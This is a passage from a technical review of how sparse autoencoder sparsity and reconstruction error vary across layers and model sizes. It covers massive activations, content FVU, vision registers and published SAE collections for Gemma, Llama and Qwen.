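If these SAEs were trained with the quoted line, the two effects cancel and the penalty was equally strong in every layer. The code also averaged the error over the 768 coordinates, so the penalty would remove an isolated feature weaker than $0.00008 \times 768/2$, or about 3%, of the centred vector's norm. If the code divided by the variance instead, the penalty was stronger in later layers, and the table understates how much L0 rises with depth.

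### Comparing layers without knowing the penalty

Part of the comparison does not depend on which loss Bloom used. A weaker penalty raises both L0 and explained variance. In the example with three features, the SAE loses 0.36% of the vector's squared length before the scaling and 0.03% after it. So if the penalty alone caused the rise in L0, explained variance should rise too.

From layer 0 to layer 9, each layer's SAE uses more features than the previous layer's but explains less of the variance, a decline Bloom also noticed. The SAE explains 99.15% of the variance with 12 features at layer 0, and 92.05% with 71 at layer 9. A heavier penalty could bring layer 9's L0 down to 12, but it would lower the explained variance further. No penalty could make the two layers match on both measures, so layer 9 really is denser with dictionaries of this size.

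This argument establishes the order of the layers but not the size of the differences between them. Measuring the size would require a sparsity-fidelity curve for each layer, but the loss column gives a rough idea. From layer 4 to layer 9, the loss stays at 3.44 or 3.45 while L0 rises from 33 to 71, so layer 9 needs about twice as many active features as layer 4 for about the same loss. The comparison is imperfect because an error at layer 4 passes through eight more blocks, and an error at layer 9 through only three.

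The last layers are harder to rank by sparsity. Layer 10 has a lower L0 than layer 9 but also a lower explained variance, and a stronger penalty would produce the same pattern between two equally sparse layers. Layer 10 is denser than layer 6, since it uses more features and explains less variance, but the table doesn't show whether it is denser or sparser than layers 7 to 9.

Layer 11 uses fewer features than layers 8 and 9 and explains more of the variance, so by that measure it is sparser. But its SAE reconstruction damages the model's predictions the most, giving a loss of 3.57. One commenter thought an increase of 0.3 was substantial, roughly the gap between language models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, but another replied that losses on different texts and with different tokenizers are not really comparable. An SAE can explain more variance and still do more damage to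 predictions if it reconstructs the largest directions well but misses smaller ones that affect the next token. The active features at layers 10 and 11 are also much stronger on average, at 4.0 and 4.6, compared with 2.4 to 2.9 at layers 1 to 9. Bloom's table is good evidence that GPT-2 small becomes denser up to layer 9, but weaker evidence that it becomes sparser again afterwards.

### Normalizing the inputs

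The simplest remedy for Lang's problem is to rescale each layer's activations before training. In practical advice on training SAEs, Sam Stevens recommends an average norm of $\sqrt{d}$, or about 28 for GPT-2 small. The same $\lambda$ then removes features of the same relative strength in every layer. A commenter suggested that Bloom instead use the length of the error vector rather than its square, so that both terms of the loss grow in proportion to the activations. Bloom's later training library has settings for normalizing both the error and the activations, according to its documentation, *Training SAEs*.

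*Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* tested a more radical change on every layer of GPT-2 small. Its SAE passes each activation through a function that levels off at 1, and adds random noise during training so that small activations are unreliable. This pushes activations towards 0 or 1, so their sum is close to the number of active features. The SAE's training loss also multiplies the penalty by the square of the layer's mean norm, to keep the penalty in proportion to the squared error.

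In two ordinary training runs, layers with larger norms tended to have a higher L0, though the relationship was loose. In two runs with the normalized SAE, the relationship was not significant, but L0 still rose with depth and then fell. The pattern in GPT-2 therefore does not seem to be a by-product of growing norms.

This supports Bloom's result, particularly the fall near the end, but the experiment was small. Since an activation can't go much above 1, the SAE can't use it to represent how strong a feature is. Some dictionary entries pointed in almost the same direction, and the post suggests that the SAE had learned the same feature at several sizes. Its L0 is therefore not quite comparable to Bloom's. The post also compares L0 across layers without matching their reconstruction quality. Normalization makes the penalty equally strong at every layer, but two layers can still end up with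 different trade-offs between sparsity and reconstruction quality.

### Fixing L0 instead

A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty that longer activation vectors could weaken. If all the activations in a layer double, the same $k$ features remain the largest and the share of variance they explain stays the same.

BatchTopK, a common variant, fixes only a layer's average L0. In an example configuration from Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, $k$ is 100, and the SAE keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so one token can use more than 100 features and another fewer. The number of features each token uses still depends partly on its norm. As *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) points out, a token with a large norm has larger values for all its features, so more of them are kept regardless of its content.

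## Massive activations: how one direction can distort a comparison between layers

Matching layers by explained variance works only if the variance is spread over many directions. In the middle layers of many language models, a few tokens have such long vectors that a single direction holds nearly all the variance. An SAE can then explain over 99% of the variance while missing much of what lies in the other directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measures how much error this hides and proposes a correction.

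### Where the huge values come from

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a value in the residual stream that exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 or more times the median. In a middle layer of Meta's LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of about 40,000 values met the definition. They were always in the same two coordinates, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. In GPT-2, massive activations occur only on the first token.

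In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear suddenly after the second layer and stay almost constant until layer 30 of 32. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces this pattern to a few blocks in several Llama and Qwen models. An early MLP writes the huge values, the residual stream carries them forward, and one or more late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign.

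The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. This map turns the token's representation towards a direction that the early MLP strongly amplifies. In the models tested, over 98% of vocabulary items developed massive activations when placed first. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single coordinate of the early MLP's input controls whether a token develops them.

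These tokens usually also become attention sinks, which attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Each block rescales its input, and on these tokens the rescaling shrinks everything except the massive activations to almost nothing. The attention heads therefore receive nearly the same input from these tokens in every text. A head can direct its attention to them when it has little to add to the residual stream.

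The exact values of massive activations carry almost no information about the text. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, the model's predictions collapsed, but setting them to their averages changed almost nothing. Attention sinks also don't require such large values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra normalization step after each block. Its largest activation was 520 instead of 3,818, but it had nearly as many sinks and predicted text slightly better. Two models of similar ability can therefore differ greatly in the size of their largest activations.

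### From a few long vectors to one dominant direction

The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and rare tokens can determine it. Suppose 99 tokens in 100 have vectors of length 1 pointing in varied directions, while the hundredth has length 60 and always points the same way. The variance along that direction is about $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 60^2 \approx 36$, and the variance along all other directions combined is about 1, so that direction accounts for about 97% of the total.

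Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a general version for activations whose mean has not been subtracted. Let $c$ be the first token's squared length divided by the summed squared lengths of all other tokens. The largest direction then holds at least

$$\frac{c+\alpha}{c+1}$$

of the total squared length, where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other tokens align with the first. If $c$ is 20, the share is at least 95% even with no alignment.

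They also tested the cause in Llama 3 8B by deleting the first layer's MLP output for the first token only. That token's vector was then at most twice as long as the others, the attention sinks disappeared, and the activations no longer collapsed onto one direction.

### Correcting the explained variance

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with $k = 64$ on the middle block of ten language models: GPT-2, four sizes of Pythia, Qwen-2.5-7B, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Gemma 2. Each dictionary had four times as many entries as the residual stream has dimensions. They trained the SAEs on five million tokens of Wikipedia text and repeated most runs with three to five random seeds. The first principal component accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

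Their correction separates this component from the rest. The SAE's error vector has one part along the component and another perpendicular to it, and the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the total squared error. The variance of the activations splits in the same way. If $w_1$ is the first component's share of the variance, then

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{1} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}.$$

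Here $\text{FVU}_1$ is the unexplained fraction along the first component, and content FVU is the unexplained fraction of everything else. The SAEs reconstruct the first component almost perfectly, with less than 0.3% of the total error lying along it. Dropping that term gives

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w_1}.$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, one direction holds 99.888% of the variance ($w_1$), which leaves 0.112% for all the others. The total FVU is 0.037%, so the SAE explains 99.96% of the variance overall. But $0.037/0.112$ is 0.33, so it leaves a third of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

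| Model | First component's share | Explained variance | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 98.0% | 11.3% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 99.0% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.1% | 22.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.7% | 28.4% |
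| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% |

The Qwen SAE has the best explained variance of the nine SAEs but the worst content FVU. The Gemma-2-9B SAE has the worst explained variance, but its content FVU ranks in the middle.

The first component is important, though the term "content" might suggest otherwise. When Delisle and Tan replaced each token's value along this component with the average, Qwen's loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44. But that value is only one number per token, so reconstructing it well reveals little about how many features are active.

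### One direction, many features

TopK SAEs often use dozens of features to represent the first component, although one would be enough, or two if its value can be positive or negative. Suppose a vector has a component of length 10 along the dominant direction. One feature pointing in that direction with an activation of 10 reconstructs it. Two features tilted 60 degrees to opposite sides, each with an activation of 10, also reconstruct it because their sideways parts cancel. The tilt can be in any perpendicular direction, so there are infinitely many solutions, and the TopK loss is the same for all of them.

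Each of the ten models had between 38 and 106 of these partly aligned features, about 1% of the alive ones. Delisle and Tan counted a feature as shared between two runs if its directions in the two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By that standard, 0% to 2.6% of the partly aligned features recurred, compared with roughly half of the whole dictionary. The partly aligned features also dominated the rankings of important features, because when one is removed, nothing cancels its partner's sideways part. In the five most affected models, only 5% to 11% of the 50 most important features recurred.

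A penalty on activation size largely solves this problem, because the two tilted features have a combined activation of 20, while the aligned one has an activation of only 10. When Delisle and Tan added one to their GPT-2 SAEs, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, with hardly any change in L0 or reconstruction quality. In ReLU SAEs, which always have this penalty, the share was 95% to 100% in every model they tested.

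The partly aligned features also take up some of the 64 active slots. On GPT-2's few very long vectors, about 63 of the 64 active features were at least slightly aligned with the first component. On ordinary tokens, the figure was about 3 in GPT-2 and 27 in Qwen. The same L0 can therefore leave very different numbers of features to describe the content.

To remedy this, Delisle and Tan subtract the first component before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. In the models where important features had recurred less often than average, the top-50 share rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Qwen's content FVU fell from 33% to 22%, and the damage to its predictions fell by 44%. Content FVU improved by less than 5% in relative terms in the other models, so the remedy greatly improves reconstruction only where the first component is extremely dominant.

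### What this does to comparisons between layers

Massive activations appear in early layers and disappear in late ones, so $w_1$ changes greatly with depth. Delisle and Tan measured $w_1$ at every layer of Pythia-160M. The last column below shows the calculated explained variance that an SAE would report if its content FVU were 15% at every layer.

| Pythia-160M, output of | First component's share | Explained variance at 15% content FVU |
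|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0% | 85.8% |
| Layer 1 | 21.0% | 88.2% |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 93.9% |
| Layer 4 | 93.3% | 99.0% |
| Layer 7 | 90.8% | 98.6% |
| Layer 9 | 78.1% | 96.7% |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% | 91.8% |
| Layer 11 | 64.0% | 94.6% |

The SAEs in this example are equally good at every layer, yet their explained variance rises by 13 points and then falls by 7. In Pythia-1.4B, the first component accounts for 94% of the variance at layer 3, 93% at layer 12 and 11% at the final layer. If layers were matched by explained variance, SAEs in the middle of the model would therefore have to meet a much lower standard than SAEs at either end.

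Measurements of published SAEs show the same effect. Delisle and Tan evaluated several SAEs from Google's Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 collections on new text. The SAEs compared in the table all have about 131,000 dictionary entries for Gemma 2 9B and about 65,000 for Gemma 3 1B.

| Model | Layer | L0 | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 | 89 | 14.7% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21 | 110 | 14.6% | 22.7% |
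| Gemma 2 9B | 35 | 95 | 18.7% | 19.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7 | 57 | 5.0% | 10.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 13 | 60 | 11.3% | 24.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22 | 62 | 17.1% | 23.2% |

By total FVU, layer 35 of Gemma 2 9B is denser than layer 21, and Gemma 3 1B becomes steadily denser with depth. By content FVU, layer 21 is the densest of the three Gemma 2 9B layers, because it has the largest error despite using the most features. Most of the increase in Gemma 3 1B by this measure comes before layer 13, and the later layer is slightly easier to reconstruct than layer 13. The exact shape of the relationship between density and depth is uncertain with only three layers per model.

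Setting aside one direction seems to be enough in Pythia-160M, where the second component never holds more than about 15% of the remaining variance. The correction is harder to interpret when $w_1$ is moderate. For example, at layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, the first component still held about 36% of the variance even though the evaluation had already excluded the special start token. Some of that variance could be ordinary information that a fair comparison should keep.

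### The choice of tokens

Leaving out the first token solves the problem only in some models. It lowers $w_1$ from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 99.9% to 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, where other tokens also have massive activations. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) drops the first 200 tokens of each text because early tokens are easier to reconstruct. This excludes the first token but not massive activations later in the text.

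Passage length matters too, because longer passages contain a smaller proportion of first tokens. One published SAE for Pythia-160M explained 97.6% of the variance on 128-token passages and 88.1% on 2,049-token passages, while its content FVU barely changed, from 19% to 18%.

Other published SAEs avoid the problem through preprocessing. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 rescale every token's activation vector to the same length. The ratio of content FVU to total FVU is 1.03 on the rescaled activations and 10.9 on the original ones. For the Llama Scope SAEs, evaluated without start tokens, the ratio is between 1.02 and 1.06.

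Qwen Scope's developers removed extremely long vectors before training, so the SAEs can fail badly on tokens with such vectors. Adding back the 0.8% of tokens with the longest vectors raised the total FVU of one SAE at layer 7 from 24% to 102%, but lowered the total FVU at layer 30 from 28% to 7%. A comparison between layers can therefore depend heavily on whether these few tokens are included.

Bloom's GPT-2 figures probably do not have this problem. Delisle and Tan's middle layer corresponds to Bloom's layer 7, where the unexplained variance was 6.9%. If 97% of the variance in that calculation had been along the first component, content FVU would be about 230%, much worse than guessing the average. An SAE that inaccurate is very unlikely to have kept GPT-2's loss as low as 3.45. Even if massive activations had some influence, they would have improved the middle layers' figures more than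 the embeddings', so the true increase in density from layer 0 would be larger than Bloom's table suggests.

### Dense features

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examined dense features in Gemma 2 2B, meaning those that fire on more than a tenth of tokens. It found that only one pair consistently rebuilt most of the dominant direction, the first principal component. Many dense features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, which lets the SAE represent positive and negative values along one line.

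Dense features come at least partly from the model's activations, not just from how the SAE is trained. When Sun, Stolfo and colleagues removed the directions of the dense features from the activations and trained a new SAE, almost no dense features appeared. Removing the directions of the same number of ordinary features did not have this effect. Some dense features track a token's position in a sentence or paragraph, and others affect the confidence of the model's next prediction. More than half remain unexplained, and some may be noisy mixtures of sparse features.

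The proportion of dense features in Gemma 2 2B is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers, 24 and 25. At layer 25, 21 dense features promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a particular letter. These are a fifth of that layer's dense features, so it has about 105 in total. Each dense feature fires on at least a tenth of tokens, so all 105 together add at least 10 to L0. Dense features could therefore raise L0 at the end of this model, but they would not explain a gradual rise through its middle layers.

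### High-norm patches and registers

Vision transformers have a close counterpart to massive activations. In DINOv2, a successor to DINO, about 2% of patches have unusually long vectors, mostly in uniform background areas. *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025) summarizes the original measurements, in which all patch vectors in DINO had norms below 100, while some in DINOv2 exceeded 150. The long vectors are worse than others for reconstructing a patch's pixels but better for classifying the whole image. One interpretation is that the model reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

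Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, gave the model extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image. In a DINOv2 model trained with four registers, the long vectors, those with outlying norms, were all in the registers and no longer in the patches. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that a small set of neurons creates the long vectors. Redirecting these neurons' output to an added token has much the same effect without retraining.

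Sun, Chen and colleagues dispute the idea that these tokens store information about the image. They found massive activations in many vision transformers, in fixed coordinates but on different patches from image to image. They think both the activations and the registers act as fixed biases, as massive activations do in language models.

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, trained separate SAEs on register tokens and high-norm patch tokens in the smallest DINOv2 models. Register features seemed to represent high-level concepts, while high-norm patch features mostly represented background and texture. Features fired slightly more often in both of these SAEs than in SAEs trained on all tokens. But Varma and colleagues defined high-norm patches as the 2.37% with the largest norms, and *Do All Vision Transformers Need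 Registers?* (2026) uses the top 2% in each model. A percentile cutoff labels some patches as outliers in any model, even one where no direction dominates. Varma and colleagues also report only ordinary explained variance.

Only Delisle and Tan appear to have measured content FVU in a vision transformer. They measured it on the patches after layer 8 of DINOv2-base, using a dictionary with 6,144 entries and an average L0 of 32.

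| DINOv2-base | First component's share | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without registers | 96.2% | 1.3% | 34.3% |
| Trained with four registers | 4.0% | 42.8% | 44.1% |

The model with registers looks 33 times harder to reconstruct when measured by total FVU, but the difference is less than a third when measured by content FVU. The SAEs were trained on only 512 small images, so the exact values may not hold for ordinary photographs, but the gap between the two measures is too large to depend on the choice of images. Content FVU seems not to have been measured at other depths of DINOv2 or in CLIP, so it is unclear how much of the 99% explained variance that Joseph and colleagues report at CLIP's layer 9 comes from a single direction.

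## Larger language models: error at a fixed number of features

Bloom trained an SAE on every layer of GPT-2 small with the same penalty, so the differences between layers appeared mainly as L0 rising with depth. For most of the SAE collections released since then for larger language models, developers instead chose a few values of L0 and used them at every layer. A denser layer then has a larger reconstruction error rather than a higher L0, and the model may lose more performance when it runs on the reconstruction.

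### Five collections of SAEs

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They trained several SAEs per layer with different sparsity penalties and did not yet fix L0, so each layer has its own sparsity-fidelity curve. They also rescaled each layer's activations by a constant so that the average squared length was 1, which removes the bias that Lang pointed out to Bloom.

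Because of the rescaling, the penalty $\lambda$ can be read as a fraction of the average squared length. If the features are perpendicular, using one of strength $a$ lowers the squared error by $a^2$ but adds a penalty of $\lambda$, so the SAE should use it only if $a^2 > \lambda$. In the middle of Gemma 2 9B, a $\lambda$ of 0.0006 gave an L0 of about 50, so roughly 50 features per token each accounted for more than 0.06% of the average squared length.

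*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) sets L0 to 50 at all 32 layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Its SAEs use a TopK rule during training and a threshold afterwards, so a token uses 50 features on average instead of exactly 50.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, covered five sizes of Gemma 3. Their penalty grows with the squared distance from a target $L_0^*$:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^*}\left(\lVert z\rVert_0 - L_0^*\right)^2.$$

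An SAE is therefore penalised for using too few features as well as too many. A second penalty targets dense features, and a strong version of it eliminated every feature that fired on more than a tenth of tokens. Dense features are especially common in the last layers of Gemma 2 2B, but once eliminated they can't raise L0. Sparser features must then represent the same information, or it becomes part of the error.

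The two newest collections are for Alibaba's Qwen models. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covered seven models, and He, Wang and colleagues covered versions of Qwen3 that Alibaba tuned to follow instructions.

| Collection | Models with SAEs at every layer | SAE type | L0 | Dictionary entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | JumpReLU | Varies with the penalty | 16K, plus 65K (2B) or 131K (9B) |
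| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | TopK, then a threshold | 50 | 32K and 128K |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | JumpReLU | 10 and 100 | 16K and 256K |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | TopK | 50 and 100 | 32K to 128K |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (2026) | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B | JumpReLU | 80, plus 160 (1.7B) | 16K, plus 65K (1.7B) |

The developers present their results by layer mostly as plots. Lieberum and colleagues describe performance as consistent across evenly spaced layers, with smooth variation. He, Shu and colleagues plot all 32 layers and give a number for layer 15, where replacing Llama's activations with the larger dictionary's reconstructions raised its loss by 0.162. They compute explained variance without subtracting the mean, which makes it higher than in the other collections. McDougall and colleagues plot the trade-off for Gemma 3 1B. *Qwen-Scope*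 is mainly about uses for the features, such as steering a model's output.

For the Gemma collections, the most useful measure by depth is therefore Delisle and Tan's content FVU, which was highest at the middle layer tested in both Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 1B.

### Weak recovery in layers 2 to 4 of Qwen3-1.7B

He, Wang and colleagues found the clearest pattern in lost performance by replacing the residual stream after each of Qwen3-1.7B's 28 blocks with its reconstruction and measuring how much the model's loss rose. The model kept most of its original performance at layers 0 and 1, markedly less at layers 2 to 4, and gradually more from layer 5 to layer 27.

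Explained variance stayed high at every layer, so it would not have revealed the drop. SAEs trained on MLP outputs showed a similar pattern of recovery, which He, Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the drop reflects a stage in the model's processing rather than something peculiar to the residual stream.

In Qwen3-1.7B, recovery is worst after only three to five of the 28 blocks and better in the middle layers. This does not match the dense middle found in smaller models. BERT was densest in its middle layers, and in GPT-2 small, L0 rose through the first nine of the twelve blocks.

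However, the two kinds of measurement can disagree even within one model. In Bloom's table for GPT-2 small, the SAE adds about 0.18 to the loss after three blocks but about 0.15 after four to nine blocks, while L0 nearly triples between the third block and the ninth. If Bloom had held L0 at 26, its value after three blocks, the SAE would probably have added more to the loss in the later layers than it did after three blocks. Qwen's result is therefore evidence that its early layers are fragile under reconstruction, but weaker evidence that they contain the largest number of active features.

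Massive activations could be part of the explanation. They appear after an early block and can keep explained variance high. The Qwen Team filtered out extremely long vectors before training and found them most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. He, Wang and colleagues describe no such filter.

This would fit the combination of high explained variance and poor recovery at layers 2 to 4, but it would not explain the gradual improvement afterwards, because massive activations usually last until near the end of the model. Measuring content FVU at each layer would help test the idea.

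### Why an early error can cost more

The improvement from layer 5 onwards may come partly from the measure itself. An error at an early layer passes through more blocks before it reaches the output. If $\delta_\ell$ is the error in the stream after block $\ell$ and $F_{\ell+1}$ is everything the next block adds, then

$$\delta_{\ell+1} = \delta_\ell + F_{\ell+1}(x_\ell+\delta_\ell) - F_{\ell+1}(x_\ell).$$

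The original error stays in the stream, and each later block adds a new error because its input is wrong. Attention also spreads errors to other tokens. After the last block, an error on one token can affect only that token's prediction.

Suppose each block in a 28-block model makes the error 5% larger relative to the stream. An error introduced after layer 4 passes through 23 more blocks and roughly triples. An error introduced after layer 20 passes through seven and grows by about 40%. If the loss rises with the square of the final error, the same reconstruction error raises the loss nearly five times as much at layer 4 as at layer 20. The 5% is invented, and real blocks can also shrink errors, so the size of the bias must differ between models.

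This bias cannot explain the drop at layers 2 to 4, because errors at layers 0 and 1 pass through even more blocks and recovery is best there. But it could explain some or all of the gradual improvement from layer 5 to layer 27, even if those layers are equally sparse.

One way to correct for the bias is to add random errors of the same length at the same layer and measure how much the loss rises, since both kinds of error then pass through the same remaining blocks. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2026) cites earlier work which found that SAE errors can raise the loss several times as much as random ones, and that the ratio varies between layers. The damage therefore depends on the error's direction as well as its size and depth.

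### Some layers gain more from a larger dictionary

The size of the dictionary can also change how layers compare. Gao and colleagues fitted their formula for reconstruction error at a single layer of GPT-4. Zaher and colleagues fitted a simpler version separately at all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 SAEs from Gemma Scope:

$$\log L = a_0 + \beta_n \log n + \beta_k \log k + \gamma \log n \log k.$$

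Here $L$ is the error, $n$ is the number of dictionary entries and $k$ is L0. At a given $k$, the error falls in proportion to $n^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha = -(\beta_n + \gamma \log k)$. The error is each token's squared error divided by the squared length of that token's vector, averaged over tokens, so a few very long vectors cannot dominate the result. This normalization does not subtract the mean, however, so a layer whose vectors share a large constant part will look easier to reconstruct.

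Zaher and colleagues found that $\alpha$ varies between layers in both models. A larger dictionary therefore reduces the error by different factors at different layers, and the ranking of layers by error can depend on dictionary size. Measures of the activations' geometry, such as how many dimensions they vary in locally, predicted differences in $\alpha$ that depth alone did not.

A difference in $\alpha$ can considerably affect a comparison between layers. In Gao and colleagues' fit for GPT-4, $\alpha$ is about 0.18 at $k=50$. At that value, a dictionary eight times larger would cut the part of the error that depends on dictionary size by 31%. In a layer where $\alpha$ was half as large, the cut would be 17%. If this part of the error were equal in the two layers at 16,000 entries, it would differ by about a fifth at 131,000.

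The fitted formula for GPT-4 also includes a floor, which is error that does not depend on dictionary size. At $k=32$, the floor is an FVU of about 0.20, nearly half of the total of 0.42 for a dictionary with 131,072 entries. Gao and colleagues suggest that some of it may be unstructured noise in the activations. Zaher and colleagues could estimate a floor at only six layers of each Gemma model, because most layers had SAEs of just two sizes. At the other layers, a small $\alpha$ might actually be the result of a high floor.

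### Why Gao and colleagues chose a late layer

Gao and colleagues studied a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 and one three-quarters of the way through GPT-2 small. They expected a layer near the end to contain many features but not yet be specialised for predicting the next token.

Three-quarters of the way through GPT-2 small is after nine blocks, where Bloom's L0 peaked. This layer may therefore be close to the densest in the model. If the same is true of GPT-4, its errors at a given L0 are nearer to the worst case than to an average over layers. The formula may not accurately predict the error at an early layer.

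### Larger models are harder to reconstruct with the same number of features

Gao and colleagues tested the effect of model size by training TopK SAEs with $k=32$ on a series of models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. Larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. All the SAEs took activations from the same relative depth and rescaled every vector to the same length, so neither the choice of layer nor a few long vectors can account for the result.

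One possible reason is that larger models usually have a wider residual stream. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) includes a theorem about the part of a vector that is spread evenly over all directions. If the dictionary directions are perpendicular and $k$ is fixed, the share of this part that a TopK code can recover shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. For example, the 32 largest of 768 random Gaussian coordinates hold about a quarter of the total squared length, but the 32 largest of 4,096 hold only about 7%.

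The theorem describes a mathematical idealisation, not real models of different sizes. SAE dictionaries have many more directions than dimensions and adapt to the structure of the data. The theorem would apply most directly to any part of the stream that behaves like noise.

Delisle and Tan found a similar trend in the Pythia family. Content FVU rose with each increase in model size, from 11% to 28%, even though the dictionaries grew in proportion to the width of the residual stream. It hardly changed between the two Gemma 2 models.

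*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also reports a comparison on captions from the COCO image collection. Each SAE had 8,192 dictionary entries. BGE and F2LLM are families of models that turn a text into a single vector for tasks such as search.

| Models compared | Residual error at $k=32$ | Residual error at $k=128$ |
|---|---|---|
| BGE base and large | 0.188 and 0.192 | 0.135 and 0.143 |
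| Gemma 3 1B and 4B | 0.277 and 0.280 | 0.201 and 0.215 |
| F2LLM 1.7B and 4B | 0.263 and 0.304 | 0.226 and 0.274 |

The larger model has the larger error in all six comparisons, although the gap is tiny for BGE and for Gemma at $k=32$. All the models also use the same dictionary size, which puts the larger ones at a disadvantage because their dictionaries are smaller relative to the width of their vectors. The comparison therefore supports the direction of the effect but not an estimate of its size.

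### Explained variance can rise while predictions get worse

Ordinary explained variance can suggest the opposite. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, an informal research log, compares the middle layers of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The table below shows results for SAEs with $k=8$ trained on 10 million tokens.

| Middle layer, $k=8$ | Pythia-70M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error per token | 43.7 | 161.3 |
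| Variance per token | 227 | 4,131 |
| Explained variance | 80.7% | 96.1% |
| Error length relative to vector length | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Rise in loss with the SAE | 66% | 77% |

The squared error is almost four times as large in the bigger model, but the variance is 18 times as large, so explained variance improves. The error relative to each vector's length gets slightly worse, and so does the loss.

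A dominant direction probably inflates the variance. The log also includes the participation ratio, which is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and equals the number of dimensions if it is spread evenly. In Pythia-410M, the ratio falls from 112 at layer 4 to 2 at layer 5, and is 1.2 at layer 12, the middle layer in the table.

The larger model had both higher explained variance and a greater relative rise in loss at all six values of $k$, from 8 to 256. In the middle layer, Pythia-70M needed about 117 features to keep that rise to 10%, and Pythia-410M needed about 188.

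The evidence about loss is weaker than the evidence about explained variance. The experiment used one training run per setting, and the uncertainty ranges for the two models overlap at $k=8$. The rises in the log are also percentages of each model's own loss, so the same absolute rise is a larger percentage for larger models, which start with a lower loss.

Training length mattered even more. Larger SAEs need more training, but every SAE in the main comparison was trained on the same number of tokens. The table below shows the results at $k=32$ with ten times as many tokens.

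| Training tokens, $k=32$ | Rise in loss, 70M | Rise in loss, 410M | Alive features, 70M | Alive features, 410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 27% | 29% | 62% | 50% |
| 100 million | 10% | 8% | 95% | 94% |

When the SAEs were trained for longer, the larger model did better than the smaller one. At least at $k=32$, undertrained SAEs therefore explain some or all of its apparent disadvantage. The comparison at $k=8$, where the gap was widest, is unresolved. Training the Pythia-70M SAE on 50 million tokens cut its rise in loss from 66% to 33%, but the log has no matching run for Pythia-410M.

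This also casts some doubt on the trend in Delisle and Tan's Pythia results, since they trained their SAEs on only five million tokens. Undertraining is less likely to explain the GPT-4 result, because Gao and colleagues based their scaling laws for dictionary size on SAEs trained until they had nearly stopped improving.

### Width, depth and training data

Larger models in a family usually have both wider residual streams and more layers, so none of these comparisons shows whether width or depth makes reconstruction harder. The Pythia models were trained on the same text, so differences in training data are unlikely to explain the trend among them.

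Some comparisons hold width and depth fixed and change the training. Lieberum and colleagues took SAEs trained on the original Gemma 2 9B and applied them to the version that Google had tuned to follow instructions. The loss rose only slightly more than with SAEs trained on the tuned model, although the difference in FVU was somewhat larger. Tuning therefore seems to preserve most of the features that matter for prediction. But tuning is a small part of a model's training, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of training on entirely different text.

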